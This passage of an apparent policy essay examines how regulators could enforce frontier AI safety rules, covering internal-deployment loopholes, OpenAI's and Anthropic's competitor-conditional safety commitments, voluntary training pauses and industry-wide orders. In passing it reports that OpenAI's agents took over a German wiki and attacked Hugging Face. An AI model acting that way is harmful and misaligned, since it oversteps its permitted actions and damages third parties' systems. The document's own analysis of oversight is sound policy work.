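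Some companies' own rules cover more models than the law does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, uses the legal computing thresholds. Its older Preparedness Framework does not depend on them, so a model below those thresholds could still fall under the company's own policy.

A company could avoid duties that begin on release by keeping a capable model for internal use, which the AI Act's research exemption might allow. Every developer uses models internally before release, if only to test them, but no public evidence shows that any has withheld one mainly to escape these duties. The temptation will grow as models become more useful for AI research, because a company could still use a model it had withdrawn from sale to build the next one. California's law leaves less room for this because the frameworks it requires must cover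 internal use. Anthropic's policy also requires risk reports on any internal model that does large-scale research without human involvement.

A developer can avoid a territory's rule by withholding its product there, but it loses the revenue from that territory. Withholding the product can also achieve part of what the regulator wanted, because people there do not use it. This protects them much less against AI agents that can reach computers abroad. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and keeping a model off the German market would not have prevented that.

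A developer that declines the voluntary code of practice still has to comply with the AI Act. According to Soares, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while Meta did not sign. xAI, the developer of Grok (Soares calls it X), signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission can compare a signatory's conduct with its commitments, but it has to work out whether Meta's own way of complying is good enough, which could make a case against Meta slower. However, Meta cannot point to commitments under the code if the Commission sets a fine.

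### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for cases where another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can confirm such a release, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision soon after OpenAI published it.

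Under another passage in the framework, which has received less attention, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's careless release could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI formally changing its requirements or announcing anything.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations, but it did adopt commitments aimed at meeting them "where we can be confident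 that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". The Edge Singapore reported that Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles Universal-Rundle's. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

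Under these provisions, a case against one firm could add one safeguard but lead the firm to drop another. Suppose a regulator orders Anthropic to contain its agents more securely, and the company loses its lead because of the work. Anthropic would still have to obey the order, but it might no longer consider itself bound to delay a model over a biological risk that the order did not mention, even if it would have done so had it kept its lead.

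With OpenAI's provision, the problem could arise from a case against another developer. If the Commission published preliminary findings that a competitor was selling a dangerous model with poor safeguards, those findings would help OpenAI confirm that it could lower its own safeguards. The competitor's model might stay on sale for two more years while the case continued. OpenAI would have to remain more protective than the competitor, which limits how far it could lower its safeguards. But if several developers had the same provision, each could lower its safeguards toward the level of the least careful among them.

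In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published frameworks of twelve AI companies. They found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry over time. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise worded this way.

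An order binding all the main developers could improve safety beyond what its terms require. Anthropic would have more reason to be confident that its competitors were taking similar precautions, so its conditional commitments might apply. OpenAI would be less likely to find a competitor without comparable safeguards. Both effects depend on the companies' own judgment, and no public evidence shows that either company has yet changed a safeguard because of a regulator's case.

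### A pause without an order

Some developers have nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. No regulator had ordered either step.

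OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. Many tasks involving its upcoming model Astra were still on hold because the company had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

This counts against the claim that competition stops any developer from slowing down alone. But the two-week pause lasted less than a third of the median time a model stays in the lead, so it was a much easier test than the months of delay that a demanding safety rule might cause. The monitoring costs are perhaps better evidence, because they continue as long as OpenAI runs the system, whether or not its competitors pay for something similar.

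OpenAI also had reasons to act that most developers would not have had. Its agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and it could expect investigations and lawsuits. Its own framework called for halting development of a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be that capable, and it let work on Astra continue if the work met its new requirements. The slowdown was partly a response to a risk for which OpenAI had already promised a halt, and SB 53 might have let California enforce such a promise.

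OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the framework. Anthropic can also pause, and clarified in April that it could do so even when its policy does not require it. A regulator cannot rely on voluntary pauses, because the company that pauses can also decide when to resume and what its policy will require next time.

### A small number of firms

Industry-wide enforcement may be easier for advanced AI than it was for coats or car parts. Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulation of the most advanced models could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because training such models takes huge data centers and scarce chips. The FTC had to invite 310 garment manufacturers to accept orders, and the SEC settled with more than 100 financial firms. If the AI Office has about 35 enforcement staff, as Touzet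 estimated, it could assign seven to each of five developers.

Belfield also proposed letting only developers that submit to oversight acquire large numbers of advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips have only one to three suppliers, so governments could apply the condition to every developer through a few companies. Unlike a fine after a long case, the condition would take effect before a developer trained the model. It would need the support of the governments that control chip exports, and a mistaken refusal could seriously harm a developer.

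The large developers also have too much business in the EU and the United States to ignore regulators there. The Commission and the FTC have both questioned several AI companies at once, which costs far less than evaluating their models.

The number of relevant firms may not stay small. Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending on ever more computing power, and acknowledged that his proposals would be less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro suggests that better algorithms are reducing that need to some extent. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

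If the Commission ordered only the leading American developers to put safeguards on a dangerous capability, it would have a few months before others offered the same capability without safeguards. It could use that time to extend the order to companies close behind, including Chinese ones that sell in Europe. Downloadable models would be harder to deal with, because a developer cannot recall the copies that people already have.

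### Why developers ask for rules that bind everyone

Anthropic wrote in its February policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for outside bodies to oversee all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments were adequate. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested no single company could slow down without regulation. OpenAI has asked California for a rule on monitoring models during training and testing.

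Self-interest explains much of this. Like firm A in the two-firm example, a developer with expensive safeguards would want its competitors to bear the same costs. Large companies can also afford compliance staff more easily than small ones. A company that calls for regulation when none is coming takes on no new obligations, yet it gains a reason to relax its own promises. Anthropic called for industry-wide oversight in the same document where it dropped its commitment to pause.

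Other details fit less well with the explanation that Anthropic was trying to shut out smaller developers. It wrote that regulators should try to spare those developers unnecessary burdens. It also wanted outsiders, who could rule against Anthropic, to decide whether a developer's safety case was good enough.

A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. Cummins had an investment to protect when it opposed a later deadline for cleaner engines, but the earlier deadline also meant cleaner air. A regulator has more reason to be suspicious when a company asks for a rule that would mainly burden its competitors, as OpenAI's proposal in California might.

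A regulator could test how serious developers are about equal rules by proposing the arrangement that watchmakers once offered the FTC. It could ask each developer to sign an order that would take effect only when the others had signed the same one. Because each company would deal with the regulator rather than with its competitors, this should raise fewer antitrust problems than a pact among them. A developer that wants equal rules would risk little by signing, since the order would not bind it alone. If it refused, the regulator would at least learn which terms it objected to.
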